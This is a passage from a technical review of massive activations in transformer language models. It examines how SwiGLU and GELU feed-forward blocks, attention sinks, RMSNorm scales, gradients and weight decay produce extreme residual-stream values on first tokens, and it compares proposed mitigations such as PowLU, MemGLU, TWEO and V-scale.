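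Massive activations can also form when quadratic growth is limited by design. In the hybrid model that Su, Sun and colleagues trained with bounded signals, the gate signal could not exceed 4 and the up signal could not exceed 25, so no unit could produce a product above 100. Yet these limits lowered the peak on the first token only slightly. This was a single pair of training runs, but it suggests that a block, or several blocks together, can reach such values without unlimited quadratic growth in any one unit.

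### The measurement that would decide it

The main uncertainty about the quadratic form comes from units whose gates are closed. The matrix U_k treats those gates as open, so these units can make the approximation inaccurate even if SiLU passes the dominant units' signals unchanged.

In the example with 101 units, suppose the open unit has an up signal of 20 and a down weight of 1 into channel k, so it contributes 400. If each of the 100 closed units has an up signal of −8 and a down weight of 0.05, the quadratic form adds 320 for them and predicts 720, but the block's actual output is still about 400. Many small down weights could therefore make the form inaccurate in a model where most gates are closed.

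Researchers could settle the question by comparing the block's actual output F(h)_k with hᵀ U_k h in each spike channel, on real spike tokens, in all six models. They wouldn't need to build the matrices, because the outputs for h and −h always add up to hᵀ U_k h. They could instead run the step-up block a second time, on −h. If the second output is small in the spike channels, the approximation holds there, whatever the cosine similarity over all units.

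If the second output is large, the norms of U_k would not reliably predict which channels can spike. Researchers would then have to recompute the forms using only the units that are open on spike tokens. High gain could still be rare among these restricted forms, so a modified version of the account might still explain why so few channels spike.

Existing experiments give a partial answer for one model, Llama 3.2 1B. Setting channel 894 to −25 should open many of the units that are normally closed on the first token, but no massive activations appeared. Those units therefore seem to write little into the spike channels, at least in response to that channel. There is no comparable result for Qwen2.5 1.5B and QwQ-32B, where SiLU blocks most of the gate signal.

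## Which tokens trigger the amplification?

A step-up block applies the same weights to every token, so whether a token spikes depends only on its input to the block. That input has to align with the spike direction, and in Llama and Qwen models almost any token's input does if the token comes first in the text.

### Testing the whole vocabulary

Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every item in the vocabulary at the first position and counted how many became spike tokens.

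| Model | Vocabulary | Became spike tokens | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 99.6% | 113 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 99.7% | 111 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 99.8% | 300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 98.4% | 2,477 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 152,064 | 98.4% | 2,419 |
| Qwen3 8B | 151,936 | 99.9% | 106 |
| Qwen3 14B | 151,936 | 99.9% | 112 |

Vocabulary items that spike at the first position rarely spike at later ones. This is strong evidence that the position matters more than the token, because one run per vocabulary item covers every text that starts with that item. The first token cannot attend to the rest of the text, so its residual stream depends only on which token it is.

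Most exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training data. Their embeddings are still close to their initial random values, probably because training seldom updated them. The Qwen2.5 models have more than twenty times as many exceptions as the Qwen3 models, although their vocabularies are almost the same size.

All seven models come from the Llama and Qwen families, and position matters less in some other models. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B only when the input included the beginning-of-sequence token. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* reports that removing this token lowers the share of heads with a sink on the first token from 87 to 2 percent in Mistral 7B v0.3, but only from 94 to 89 percent in Llama 3.1 8B.

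### The first token's fixed linear map

Attention is the only part of a transformer that treats positions differently. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is 1 in every head. If V_a is the value matrix of head a, and O_a is the part of the final matrix that belongs to that head, the block's output for the first token is

F(h) = M h, with M = Σ_a O_a V_a

The matrix M is the same for every text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that it consistently steers first tokens toward the spike direction s. They derived M exactly, but they inferred the steering from the first tokens' spikes and did not report how closely the tokens align with s.

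A linear map can't steer every possible input toward s, because reversing the input reverses the output. The block's contribution along s is

s · (M h) = (Mᵀ s) · h

The product sᵀMh is positive only if h has a positive component along Mᵀs. Random vectors would meet that condition about half the time, so trained embeddings must share a positive component in that direction. Embeddings that stayed near their random starting values may lack it, which would explain the exceptions.

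Before reaching the step-up block, the first token passes through two attention blocks and one feed-forward block in Llama 2 7B, and through seven attention blocks and six feed-forward blocks in Qwen3 8B. Each attention block applies a fixed linear map to its normalized input, but the feed-forward blocks and the normalization are not linear.

The fixed map M does not settle whether later tokens are also steered toward s. These tokens go through the same matrices, but receive weighted averages of several tokens' values. If all tokens share the component that M turns toward s, averaging preserves it because the attention weights add up to 1. Later tokens should then be steered toward s, unless their attention heads mainly attend to tokens that lack this component or the effect depends on something that averaging removes.

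### What averaging removes

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (May 2026) proposes that the model responds to the variation that averaging removes. Averaging many different values makes the results more alike from text to text. If the values were independent and equally weighted, the standard deviation of an average of ten would be about a third that of a single value. The first token's value is never averaged, so it keeps its full variation. The paper calls this difference between positions a variance discrepancy.

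Researchers fed sequences of random tokens to Llama 2 7B and recorded the standard deviation of each coordinate across sequences in the second layer, just after attention had averaged the value vectors. The standard deviation was much higher at the first position than elsewhere and fell sharply over the next few positions. This difference remained after the attention block's final matrix was applied, so it reached the residual stream.

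*What Makes Position Zero Special?* describes a related effect with a simple model. Suppose every value vector has length 1 and the same cosine α with a common direction, and otherwise points randomly. If p_j is the attention weight on token j, the expected squared length of the output c is

E‖c‖² = α² + (1 − α²) · Σ_j p_j²

The first term comes from the shared component, which averaging preserves. The second term shrinks as attention spreads over more tokens. For the first token, the squared attention weights sum to 1, so its output has the greatest expected length.

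The measured differences in length are too small to explain the spikes by themselves. In the first layer of Llama 3.2 1B, the attention output has an average length of 1.04 for the first token, 1.03 for the second and 0.87 for the token at index 64. If amplification depended only on length, it would be almost the same for the first two tokens.

An intervention in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* also suggests that length isn't the trigger. The researchers took the averaged value o of the token at index 10 and enlarged its deviation from the overall mean μ:

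o′ = μ + λ · (o − μ)

As λ increased, the token became a strong attention sink. Multiplying the whole vector by λ instead did not produce one. The two results differ only by a multiple of the mean:

λ · o = o′ + (λ − 1) · μ

The token therefore became a sink only when its own deviation grew relative to the mean. This fits an amplifier that responds to the vector's direction, because the first intervention turns the vector away from the mean and the second leaves its direction unchanged.

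The variance explanation complements the fixed map. It identifies how the first token differs from later ones, but deviations from the mean can point anywhere, so it doesn't explain why nearly every first token ends up aligned with the same direction. The fixed map offers a reason for that shared direction but doesn't explain why later tokens don't align with it. The two explanations are compatible, although one relies on variation across texts and the other on consistency, because the spike direction s is only one of thousands. First tokens can vary widely in most directions and still have a steady component along s.

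Yona and colleagues found a possible link between the two explanations in Llama 2. After the first attention block, first tokens and later tokens occupy separate regions, and the gate signal of unit 912 in the next feed-forward block separates them perfectly. That block could turn the difference into a fixed signal for the step-up block to amplify. The evidence is correlational because Yona and colleagues did not test whether removing unit 912 makes the spikes disappear.

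### Making other tokens behave like the first

If the first token spikes because it attends only to itself, forcing another token to do the same should make it spike too. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* tested this by preventing the token at index 10 from attending to earlier tokens. That token became an attention sink in Llama 2 7B, and a similar intervention worked in Llama 3 8B.

These experiments measured attention, which can concentrate on a token even when it has no massive activations. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) measured both attention and massive activations. In texts without a beginning-of-sequence token, the researchers forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. The table shows the share of heads whose average attention weight on that token was above 0.3.

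| Model | Unmodified | Forced to attend only to itself |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.00 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.04 | 0.15 |

Massive activations appeared on the same token in all five models, though more weakly in Mistral. This result is the best causal evidence that self-attention can trigger a spike at any position. The position code itself seems to matter little, since the first token's sink did not weaken substantially in any model when Kiya and colleagues gave that token's key the code of a random later position.

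Applying the intervention to only the first three layers produced 90 to 93 percent of the full effect on attention, while applying it to three middle or late layers did almost nothing. In Llama 2 7B, changing the first layer alone also had little effect, so the mark that Yona and colleagues found after the first attention block isn't enough to create the sink in that model.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* also tested its explanation by training 152-million-parameter models with each attention head's output normalized before the final matrix. Over four runs, the ratio of the first token's largest magnitude to its mean magnitude, averaged over layers, fell from 83 to 34, and validation loss fell from 2.78 to 2.74. Attention outputs therefore influence how extreme the first token becomes. But normalizing a head's output equalizes its length, and length was not the trigger in the earlier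 intervention, so this result is weaker evidence about which property of the output matters.

### Repeated tokens

A text made of one repeated token separates two possible triggers. Each position can attend to many others, but every value it receives in the first layer is the same, so the average equals what the token would get by attending only to itself.

Kiya and colleagues built texts of 64 identical tokens, and in Llama 3.2 3B massive activations appeared at every position, although attention was spread widely. When they inserted one different token, the spikes continued up to that token and subsided after it. Attending only to itself is therefore one way for a token to receive a single unmixed value, which is enough for it to spike. The pattern also held in Llama 2 7B and Qwen2 7B, but it was weaker and depended more on the chosen tokens in Mistral and Pythia.

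Yona and colleagues had earlier proved that as a run of one repeated token grows, the last token's representation approaches the one it would have if it were the entire text, whatever fixed text precedes the run. In Llama 2, the norms of repeated tokens rose with the number of repetitions until they resembled that of the beginning-of-sequence token. Zeroing the units that amplify the first token also reduced these norms, so the same units amplify repeated tokens.

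The length of the run could explain the apparent conflict with the finding that one inserted token ends the spikes. Yona and colleagues used hundreds of repetitions in some tests, enough to dilute the earlier tokens' share of attention. They also produced sinks with groups of similar but not identical tokens, so the values don't have to match exactly.

### Full stops and newlines

In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or newline also spikes, even though it can attend to everything before it. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that such tokens attend mainly to themselves in the early layers and so are processed almost like the first token.

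Their explanation starts with the learned scales of RMSNorm. The embeddings of these tokens are nearly collinear with the scales γ, so their largest entries fall in the channels that RMSNorm enlarges most. Ignoring ε, the squared length after scaling is

‖h‖² = d · Σ_k γ_k² r_k² / Σ_k r_k²

For a token whose entries are unrelated to the scales, this is about Σ γ_k². For one collinear with them, it is larger by a factor of

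d · Σ_k γ_k⁴ / (Σ_k γ_k²)²

If a tenth of the scales are 3 and the rest are 1, this factor is 2.8, which makes the vector about 1.7 times as long. The query and the key both lengthen by this ratio, so the token's score with itself becomes 2.8 times as large, while its scores with other tokens become only 1.7 times as large. If the score with itself is positive and large enough, softmax gives most of the weight to the token itself.

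This could also explain why the spike on the full stop is smaller. If the full stop attends mainly to itself in only some heads, it should align less closely with the spike direction than the first token does.

However, Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe this route but don't test it with an intervention, and it doesn't explain why only the first full stop spikes. A second full stop has the same embedding and should attend to itself just as strongly. Even if it attends to the earlier one, both have the same value vector in the first layer. Su, Sun and colleagues also found that only the first full stop spikes in hybrid models. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the pronounced massive activations were on "Summer" and the first full stop.

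Kiya and colleagues leave open whether unmixed values explain the spikes that occur naturally in the middle of a text. One could test this directly by preventing the first full stop from attending to itself in the early layers and checking whether its spike disappears.

### Learned scales before the feed-forward block

The learned scales also affect the first token just before the amplification. Shi and colleagues measured the length of each token's input after RMSNorm in Qwen3-4B. The first token's input was about as long as the others' before layer 7, where the massive activations emerge, but much longer at layer 7.

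The first token's vector has extra length because it is concentrated in channels with large scales. A quadratic amplifier's output grows with the square of its input's length, so the extra length increases the output.

These measurements are correlational, but Shi and colleagues also removed the feed-forward block and RMSNorm separately. They concluded that the feed-forward block generates and sustains the massive activations, while RMSNorm controls their size.

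Removing RMSNorm can't isolate the effect of its learned scales, because it also removes the division by each input vector's root mean square, which changes the vector's length. Keeping the division and setting all the scales to the same value would be a cleaner test.

The scales help define the spike direction but don't separately explain why the first token spikes. The gating channel that Mao and colleagues found may also help define that direction. The length of the first token's normalized input peaks sharply at the emergence layer in Qwen3 models but keeps growing in later layers in Llama 3.1 and Mistral.

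## Are gated feed-forward blocks needed for massive activations?

Massive activations also form in models without gated feed-forward blocks, and even in a model with no feed-forward blocks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and changed only the feed-forward design. One model kept SwiGLU. The others used the older two-matrix block with a GELU activation function, a single linear layer, or extra attention blocks in place of the feed-forward blocks. The table gives each model's perplexity (lower is better) and its largest activation.

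| Feed-forward design | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 10.1 | 3,818 |
| GELU | 10.1 | 3,369 |
| Single linear layer | 12.5 | 688 |
| Attention only | 10.8 | 637 |

Each model was reportedly trained on 100 billion tokens, but the paper's appendix lists 5,000 steps of 2 million tokens each, which would be 10 billion in total.

The GELU model predicts text as well as the SwiGLU model, and its largest activation is only 12 percent smaller. That gap is too small to interpret, because changing training settings such as the learning rate and weight decay moved the SwiGLU model's largest activation between 1,447 and 12,275. SwiGLU also doesn't guarantee large values, since a SwiGLU model with much smaller attention heads reached only 291.

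The linear and attention-only models have far smaller spikes, but they also predict text less well. A linear layer with 4,096 input and 4,096 output channels has about 17 million weights, compared with 135 million in the SwiGLU block, so lower overall capacity could explain part of the difference in spike size. Spikes in both models still pass the size threshold for massive activations, but the paper doesn't give the medians needed to check the ratio of spike size to the median.

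Multiplying two linear signals is therefore an efficient way to produce massive activations, but not a necessary one. The quadratic form describes only how SwiGLU models amplify their inputs, and other designs must do it differently.

### One large step or many small ones

To explain the gap, Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that SwiGLU and GELU blocks concentrate the growth of the values in a single step, while linear and attention blocks have to accumulate it over several layers.

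A rough calculation shows why a linear block would need more steps. In a model with 4,096 channels, RMSNorm gives every input a length of 64, ignoring the learned scales. If a weight row has entries with a standard deviation of 0.02, a common value at the start of training, its length is about 1.28. An input that points exactly along the row then produces a signal of about 82. The designs differ in what they can do with such signals:

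- A SwiGLU unit multiplies two of them, which gives about 6,700. One down weight of 0.57 is enough to turn this into 3,818.
- A GELU unit passes on only one signal of 82. To reach 3,369, about 82 units with down weights of 0.5 would have to add up.
- A linear layer has no intermediate units. To reach 688 in one block, the row for that channel would have to be more than eight times its ordinary length. Ten blocks could reach the same total with ordinary rows by adding 69 each.

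The evidence is weaker for timing than for size, because the paper shows no layer-by-layer curves for the models with altered feed-forward blocks. Public models without gated blocks don't follow a single pattern. Sun, Chen and colleagues found in 2024 that massive activations build up gradually over many layers in Phi-2, which uses GELU, and in OPT, which uses the similar ReLU function. Owen and colleagues saw several separate increases in the intermediate layers of Falcon 2 11B. In a GPT-2 model they trained, massive activations first appeared in the second layer. A GELU block may be able to produce a spike in one step, but this doesn't happen in every GELU model.

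### What amplifies in a GELU block

A feed-forward block without a gate has two matrices:

F(h) = W_down · GELU(W_up h)

GELU, like SiLU, leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. Without a second signal to multiply by, a GELU unit's output grows only linearly with a large positive input, not quadratically. *Divine Benevolence is an x²* (2026) makes a similar comparison for ReLU, where a gated unit with a single input is piecewise quadratic and an ordinary unit is piecewise linear.

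Since GELU itself doesn't amplify, the amplification has to come from the two matrices. Liang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *TWEO*, explain it with the singular value decomposition of the up-projection:

W_up = Σ_i s_i · u_i v_iᵀ

Each v_i is a direction of length 1 in the block's input, and u_i is the matching direction among the intermediate units. The singular value s_i is the factor by which the matrix stretches an input along v_i. Let w_k be the row of W_down that feeds channel k. If one ignores GELU, the block's output in that channel is

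F(h)_k ≈ Σ_i s_i · (w_k · u_i) · (v_i · h)

A term is large if its singular value is large, the down-projection row is aligned with u_i, and the input is aligned with v_i.

Liang and colleagues checked this on ViT-B, an image model with GELU blocks. In the first feed-forward block that produced an extreme value, the value was 880. They calculated only the leading term, for which s_1 was 18.189, w_k · u_1 was −9.1847 and v_1 · h was −5.6165. The two minus signs cancel:

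18.189 × 9.1847 × 5.6165 ≈ 938

When Liang and colleagues included GELU, the estimate fell to 884, within 0.5 percent of the actual value. One direction therefore accounts for almost the whole spike. They write that the formula was almost always accurate for other extreme values too, but they give numbers only for this one. They note that the formula can predict extreme values that don't occur, because it leaves out the activation function.

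The same formula can explain why few channels spike in a GELU model. As in a SwiGLU block, the channels rise together in fixed ratios, because their leading terms share the factor v_1 · h. The gain of channel k is s_1 · |w_k · u_1|, which corresponds to the leading eigenvalue in a SwiGLU block. Only a few channels spike if only a few rows w_k align with u_1. The ViT-B example gives the alignment for one row, so it doesn't show how rare such rows are.

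GELU blocks also seem to use more units than SwiGLU blocks do to produce a massive activation. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (Yang, Kim and Kim, 2024) reports the largest input to each linear layer and the largest value in the residual stream for a range of models, measured on 512 text samples. In gated models, the inputs to the down-projection spike in some early and late layers, and these spikes coincide with the rise and fall of the largest residual-stream values. In OPT, MPT, Pythia, Falcon and Phi-2, which have no gates, the residual stream still reaches large values but the inputs to the down-projection stay modest, as one would expect if many moderate signals add up in the same channel. In the rough calculation above, the largest intermediate value is about 6,700 in the SwiGLU block but only 82 in the GELU block.

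### Why the activation function may still matter

The singular-vector formula doesn't explain why the GELU model's largest activation was about five times that of the linear and attention-only models. The formula should suit attention blocks even better than GELU blocks, because on the first token each attention head multiplies its input by two matrices, with no activation function for the formula to ignore. But the attention-only model's largest activation was only 637.

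One possible reason is that a linear amplifier strong enough to produce a large spike also affects ordinary tokens. In the ViT-B example, the product of the first two factors is 167. Ignoring the learned scales, v_1 · h is typically about 1 in magnitude for an input in a random direction, so a purely linear block would add or subtract about 167 in this channel on an ordinary token.

GELU can prevent much of this. For every x, GELU(x) − GELU(−x) = x, so the difference between the block's outputs for h and −h exactly equals the linear estimate. If the figure of 884 comes from applying GELU to the leading term alone, reversing that term would give 884 − 938, or −54, where a linear block would give −938. So the GELU amplifier, like the SwiGLU amplifier, responds mainly to one side of its direction. Other parts of the input can also push the units' signals below zero on ordinary tokens, which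 would turn the amplifier off there. Training could then raise the gain without disturbing most of the text. The ablation doesn't test this explanation. A good test would be to measure how ordinary tokens affect the spike channels in all four models.

### Slowing the growth inside gated blocks

Several groups have changed the SwiGLU amplifier, mostly to make low-precision formats easier to use, since extreme values inside the block can do a lot of damage in these formats. Yang and colleagues ranked the linear layers of Mistral 7B by how much a few tokens stood out in their inputs. Storing the inputs to the top four layers in 8 bits raised perplexity from 8.35 to 69.45, while doing the same for four layers from the middle of the ranking had no measurable effect.

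*PowLU* replaces the SiLU function in the gate. For a positive gate signal x, the new gate is

x^(3 / (√x + 1)) · σ(x)

where σ(x) is the fraction of the signal that SiLU lets through. For negative signals the new gate is the same as SiLU. The next table shows the output of one unit when its gate and up signals both equal x.

| x | SwiGLU | PowLU |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 9 | 81 | 47 |
| 25 | 625 | 125 |
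| 100 | 10,000 | 351 |

The paper describes the growth as approaching a linear rate. The formula implies that the gate alone peaks at about 5.3 when x is near 13 and then slowly declines towards 1. A PowLU unit can therefore never enlarge its up signal more than about 5.3 times, however large its gate signal is.

This limit did little harm to performance. A mixture-of-experts model with 7.9 billion parameters, trained on 600 billion tokens, scored higher with PowLU than with SwiGLU on 14 of 17 benchmarks. A model with 124 billion parameters, trained on 800 billion tokens, scored higher with PowLU on 12 of 17. In a smaller model, the training loss was 1.912 with PowLU and 1.910 with SwiGLU. In a large 8-bit training run, the loss jumped suddenly several times with SwiGLU after about 76,000 steps, but not with PowLU.

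*PowLU* reports a narrower range than with SwiGLU for both the inputs to the down-projection and the gradients, but it doesn't measure the residual stream. Smaller values inside the block make massive activations harder to produce, but in a GELU model, a block produced them from modest intermediate values.

Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, limited the gate more severely. Their MemGLU gate is

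c · tanh(x) / cosh(x)

The gate function peaks at x = 0.88 and then falls back to zero, so a very large gate signal closes the unit. The constant c makes the gate's typical size at the start of training match SiLU's. In the larger models, c is about 0.70 and the gate never exceeds 0.35.

Ge and colleagues compared MemGLU with SwiGLU in models with 9 million and 30 million parameters, using three pairs of training runs at each size. The final loss was 0.11 percent lower with MemGLU in the smaller models and 0.12 percent higher in the larger ones. So small models can learn about equally well without a gate that keeps growing.

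Models already trained with SwiGLU rely on large gate signals. In the 30-million-parameter models, only 5 percent of gate signals were above 0.88, but they supplied 55 percent of the summed squares of the units' outputs. Holding the gate constant above that point, without retraining, raised the loss by 0.12, and setting it to zero there raised the loss by 0.96. These results come from models that had already learned to use large gate signals, so they are poor evidence that the architecture needs them.

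Ge and colleagues measured the average size of the gate outputs, the products and the block's total output, but not the largest values in the residual stream. The block's total output was about 20 percent smaller on average with MemGLU. However, an average over all tokens is a poor measure of a few extreme values, and models this small might not have produced spikes above 100 with SwiGLU either. The hybrid model with bounded gate and up signals, whose residual-stream peak barely fell, is better evidence about massive activations.

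In *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale*, Hernández-Cano, Garbaya and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 420 billion tokens. Its feed-forward blocks had no gate and used xIELU, an activation function that grows quadratically for positive inputs. They tracked outliers by kurtosis, which is high when a few entries of a vector are much larger than the rest. The model's kurtosis stayed orders of magnitude below that of a Llama-style baseline with SwiGLU, so they questioned whether quadratic growth alone explains the instability of SwiGLU models in 8-bit training.

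The model also normalizes each block's output instead of its input, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the activation function. The measurements include the residual stream, but they average kurtosis over all tokens. With 2,048 channels, a token's kurtosis can't exceed 2,048 under the usual definition, so a single spike token in a text of 4,096 tokens would raise the average by at most 0.5. The large difference from the baseline must therefore come mostly from outliers on many tokens, and the result doesn't rule out massive activations on the first token.

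### Penalizing large values in the residual stream

Liang and colleagues left the feed-forward block unchanged and added a penalty to the training loss. They argued that extreme values come from the trained weights rather than from particular inputs. Qwen2.5 0.5B produced values above 1,000 when they fed it random noise, whereas an untrained copy stayed below 10 on real text. This fits the finding that almost any token can spike in first position. The training data may still matter, because the weights were learned from them.

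The penalty, called TWEO, applies to the residual stream at the end of every layer. It is the average of

(|r| / 3)⁴

over all layers, tokens and channels, multiplied by 0.01. The fourth power makes it negligible for ordinary values and enormous for massive ones. Suppose a model has 1,024 channels, and one value in a text of 1,024 tokens stays at 1,000 through every layer. That value alone adds about 118 to the loss, compared with a normal language-modelling loss of about 3. A value of 20 adds only about 0.00002.

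The main language experiments used GPT-2 models, whose feed-forward blocks use GELU. The table shows the largest activation during training and the final perplexity in 16-bit training.

| Model | Largest activation, standard | Largest activation, TWEO | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, TWEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 823 | 17 | 20.04 | 18.68 |
| GPT-2 Medium, 350M | 24,563 | 19 | 16.77 | 15.18 |
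| GPT-2 Large, 774M | 32,361 | 18 | 14.78 | 13.79 |
| GPT-2 XL, 1.6B | 32,889 | 19 | 13.84 | 12.39 |

The standard versions of GPT-2 Medium and Large collapsed during training, so their perplexities come from the best checkpoint before the collapse. The penalty lowered perplexity in the other two comparisons, where the standard versions didn't collapse. It also kept the largest activation at 20 in a 7-billion-parameter model trained in 8 bits. In ViT-B, it cut the largest activation from 1,579 to 38 with no change in accuracy.

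Blocks without gates can produce values far above 10,000, as they do in the standard GPT-2 models. The TWEO models show that GELU networks can learn to predict text well without such values. TWEO's penalty acts on large values whatever their source, so its success doesn't test the singular-vector explanation. Testing that explanation would require checking whether the penalty removes the alignment between the down-projection rows and u_1 or only lowers the singular value. TWEO's language experiments also don't show how the penalty would change a SwiGLU model, where a single unit can supply most of a spike.

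## Why does training give high gain to so few channels?

An explanation based on training has to cover three features of a step-up block: some gains grow very large, the large gains belong to single channels instead of mixtures of many, and only a few channels have them. In the weights, these features appear as a few units with long, nearly collinear gate and up rows and a few very large down weights. The evidence is good on what makes values grow and what limits them, but only partial on why the growth concentrates in single channels. Nobody has yet found what determines which channels stay large.

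### How weight decay can align the gate and up rows

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, much like a penalty on squared weights. Fishman and colleagues argued that such a penalty pushes a SwiGLU unit's gate row g and up row u towards the same line. They add (μ/2)(‖g‖² + ‖u‖²) to the loss and consider a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. Let x_n be the unit's n-th training input and δ_n the derivative of the loss with respect to the unit's output. If small changes in the gate signal barely change σ(g · x_n), the fraction that SiLU lets through, the stationary point satisfies

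u = A g and g = A u, with A = −(1/μ) Σ_n δ_n σ(g · x_n) · x_n x_nᵀ

Fishman and colleagues conclude that the rows must be equal or opposite. However, the last step of their proof has a gap. Adding and subtracting the two equations gives

A(g + u) = g + u and A(g − u) = −(g − u)

If A has both 1 and −1 as eigenvalues, g + u and g − u can both be nonzero. The gate and up rows must then have the same length, but the angle between them can be anything. For example, suppose a unit learns to output h_1 · h_2, where h_2 is always large and positive and h_1 is equally often positive and negative. Its up row can converge to the h_1 direction and its gate row to the h_2 direction, so the two rows are at a right angle.

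The conclusion does hold if the loss pushes the unit's output in the same direction on every input, because A then can't have both positive and negative eigenvalues. A unit that only enlarges a spike might meet this condition.

The theorem also assumes that training reaches a stationary point, and large language models probably don't reach one. It assumes an ordinary squared penalty too, whereas Llama-style training uses the AdamW optimizer, which applies weight decay separately and rescales each weight's gradient. With AdamW, the two equations no longer share one symmetric matrix.

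The assumption about the gate has some support. After 200 billion tokens of training, about 96.5 percent of the gate signals in one outlier unit exceeded 2.7 in magnitude. At those magnitudes, the slope of σ is at most 0.06, compared with its maximum of 0.25.

Fishman and colleagues also observed alignment while training a model with the Llama 2 7B design. In one outlier unit, the correlation between the two rows was low after 8 billion tokens and rose sharply between 125 and 210 billion, while the rows grew longer. Another unit developed a strongly negative correlation, which the theorem also allows. Training in an 8-bit format broke down at about the same stage, and keeping the down-projection's input in higher precision prevented the breakdown.

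This alignment comes too late to explain how massive activations first appear. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had a spike of 3,818 after at most 100 billion tokens. The outliers that Fishman and colleagues studied also differ from massive activations. They were products inside the block and appeared sporadically, whereas massive activations are nearly constant spikes in the residual stream.

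Alignment alone can't produce a very high gain. The theorem also doesn't involve the down-projection, so it can't explain which channels receive the unit's output.

### Gradients that collect on the first token

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, looked to backpropagation, the backward pass that computes each weight's gradient, to explain why massive activations grow. Because of RMSNorm, the length of a residual-stream vector hardly affects what the blocks compute, but it does affect the gradients that flow back through the normalization.

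Attention routes gradients backwards with the same weights it uses to route values forwards. If a_ts is the attention weight from token t to token s, and g_t is now the gradient at token t's head output, the gradient at token s's value vector is

Σ_t a_ts · g_t, summed over t ≥ s

A token that receives much attention therefore collects many gradients. Suppose a head gives half its attention to the first token in a text of 2,048 tokens. The attention weights on that token add up to about 1,024, while those on each other token add up to about 0.5 on average. If all the g_t pointed the same way, the first token's gradient would be about 2,000 times the average for the other tokens.

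Real gradients partly cancel, but the first token's gradient is still much larger than those of later tokens. Chen and colleagues compared the gradient at the first token's normalized attention input with the average over the next 31 tokens. The ratio was typically between 10 and 100, both in models they trained and in public ones such as Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. They call this concentration a gradient sink. Most of the excess came through the value vectors and some through the keys. None came through the first token's query, because that token gives itself an attention weight of 1 whatever its query is.

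RMSNorm then reduces the gradient. For a residual-stream vector r with root mean square rms(r), it multiplies the gradient's length by at most

max_k |γ_k| / rms(r)

The first token's activations in Llama 2 7B have a root mean square of about 46, so if the learned scales γ_k are no larger than 1, normalization passes back at most about 1/46 of the gradient's length. Chen and colleagues found that where activations were largest, the attention branch amplified gradients most and normalization shrank them most. The total gradient in the residual stream therefore changed little across a block.

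To test whether these gradients cause the spikes, they trained models with a modification called V-scale, which replaces each value vector v with

v · ‖v‖² / (‖v‖² + C)

C is a learned constant for each head that starts at about the typical squared length of a value vector. Sink tokens usually have short value vectors, so V-scale weakens their gradients most. If ‖v‖² is C/9, gradients perpendicular to v shrink to 10 percent of their original size and gradients along v to 28 percent. If ‖v‖² is 9C, perpendicular gradients are 90 percent of their original size and gradients along v are 108 percent.

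In a model with 0.3 billion parameters, V-scale cut the median gradient ratio from 40.3 to 5.6. The first token's residual-stream vector became much shorter, while the attention sinks stayed strong. The pattern was the same at 1 billion parameters, where WikiText perplexity was 22.83 with V-scale and 22.84 without it. The largest reduction was in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which V-scale doesn't change directly.

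V-scale also shrinks the values, so Chen and colleagues trained another 0.3-billion-parameter model in which they changed only the gradients. The first token's vector was again much shorter, and substantial sinks remained. This control is the best evidence that gradients on the first token help cause massive activations.

The theory doesn't explain why training would lengthen the vector, since nothing in the loss rewards small gradients. One possible reason is that RMSNorm ignores length, so the gradient that comes back through it is perpendicular to the vector, and a perpendicular step always makes a vector longer. Large gradients would lengthen the vector quickly until its length made the gradients smaller. This is only a sketch, because training changes the weights and not the vector itself, and the experiments don't test it.

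One result from Sun, Canziani and colleagues seems to conflict with the gradient explanation. When they left the first 1,024 positions of each text out of the training loss, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46 to 13 percent, but the largest activation rose from 3,818 to 38,470. If sinks were the main source of pressure toward large activations, the largest activation should have shrunk as sinks became less common. The comparison is imperfect because they measured sinks on sampled sentences that may have been shorter than the contexts the loss covered.

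The gradient explanation also can't account for the small number of channels, because the bound depends only on the vector's total size. If all 4,096 channels of the first token in Llama 2 7B had a magnitude of 46, the bound would be the same as it is with two huge values, and no value would count as a massive activation.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, found that training responds to the total size of the first token's vector. In one copy of a 51-million-parameter model, they doubled the weights that write to the largest channel. In a second copy, they enlarged the top 16 channels together so that the first token's root mean square rose by the same amount. After 300 more training steps, the excess had shrunk by 73 percent in the first copy and 71 percent in the second. These reductions were similar even though the first change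 had distorted the vector's direction 11 times as much, so training was evidently correcting the size and not the direction.

They also removed large channels one at a time to check whether the gradient varies inversely with the root mean square. The results were consistent with this, but the test was weak because removing the largest channel changed the root mean square by only about 5 percent. The product of the gradient and the root mean square would have stayed nearly constant even if the gradient hadn't changed.

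### How weight decay limits the size

Sun, Canziani and colleagues varied the training settings of their 7-billion-parameter SwiGLU model one at a time. The setting β₂ controls the length of the optimizer's running average of squared gradients.

| Change from the baseline | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| No weight decay | 12,275 | 10.4 |
| Learning rate divided by 4 | 1,447 | 11.8 |
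| Learning rate divided by 2 | 2,251 | 10.7 |
| Learning rate doubled | 3,773 | 10.0 |
| Learning rate multiplied by 4 | 2,723 | 10.2 |
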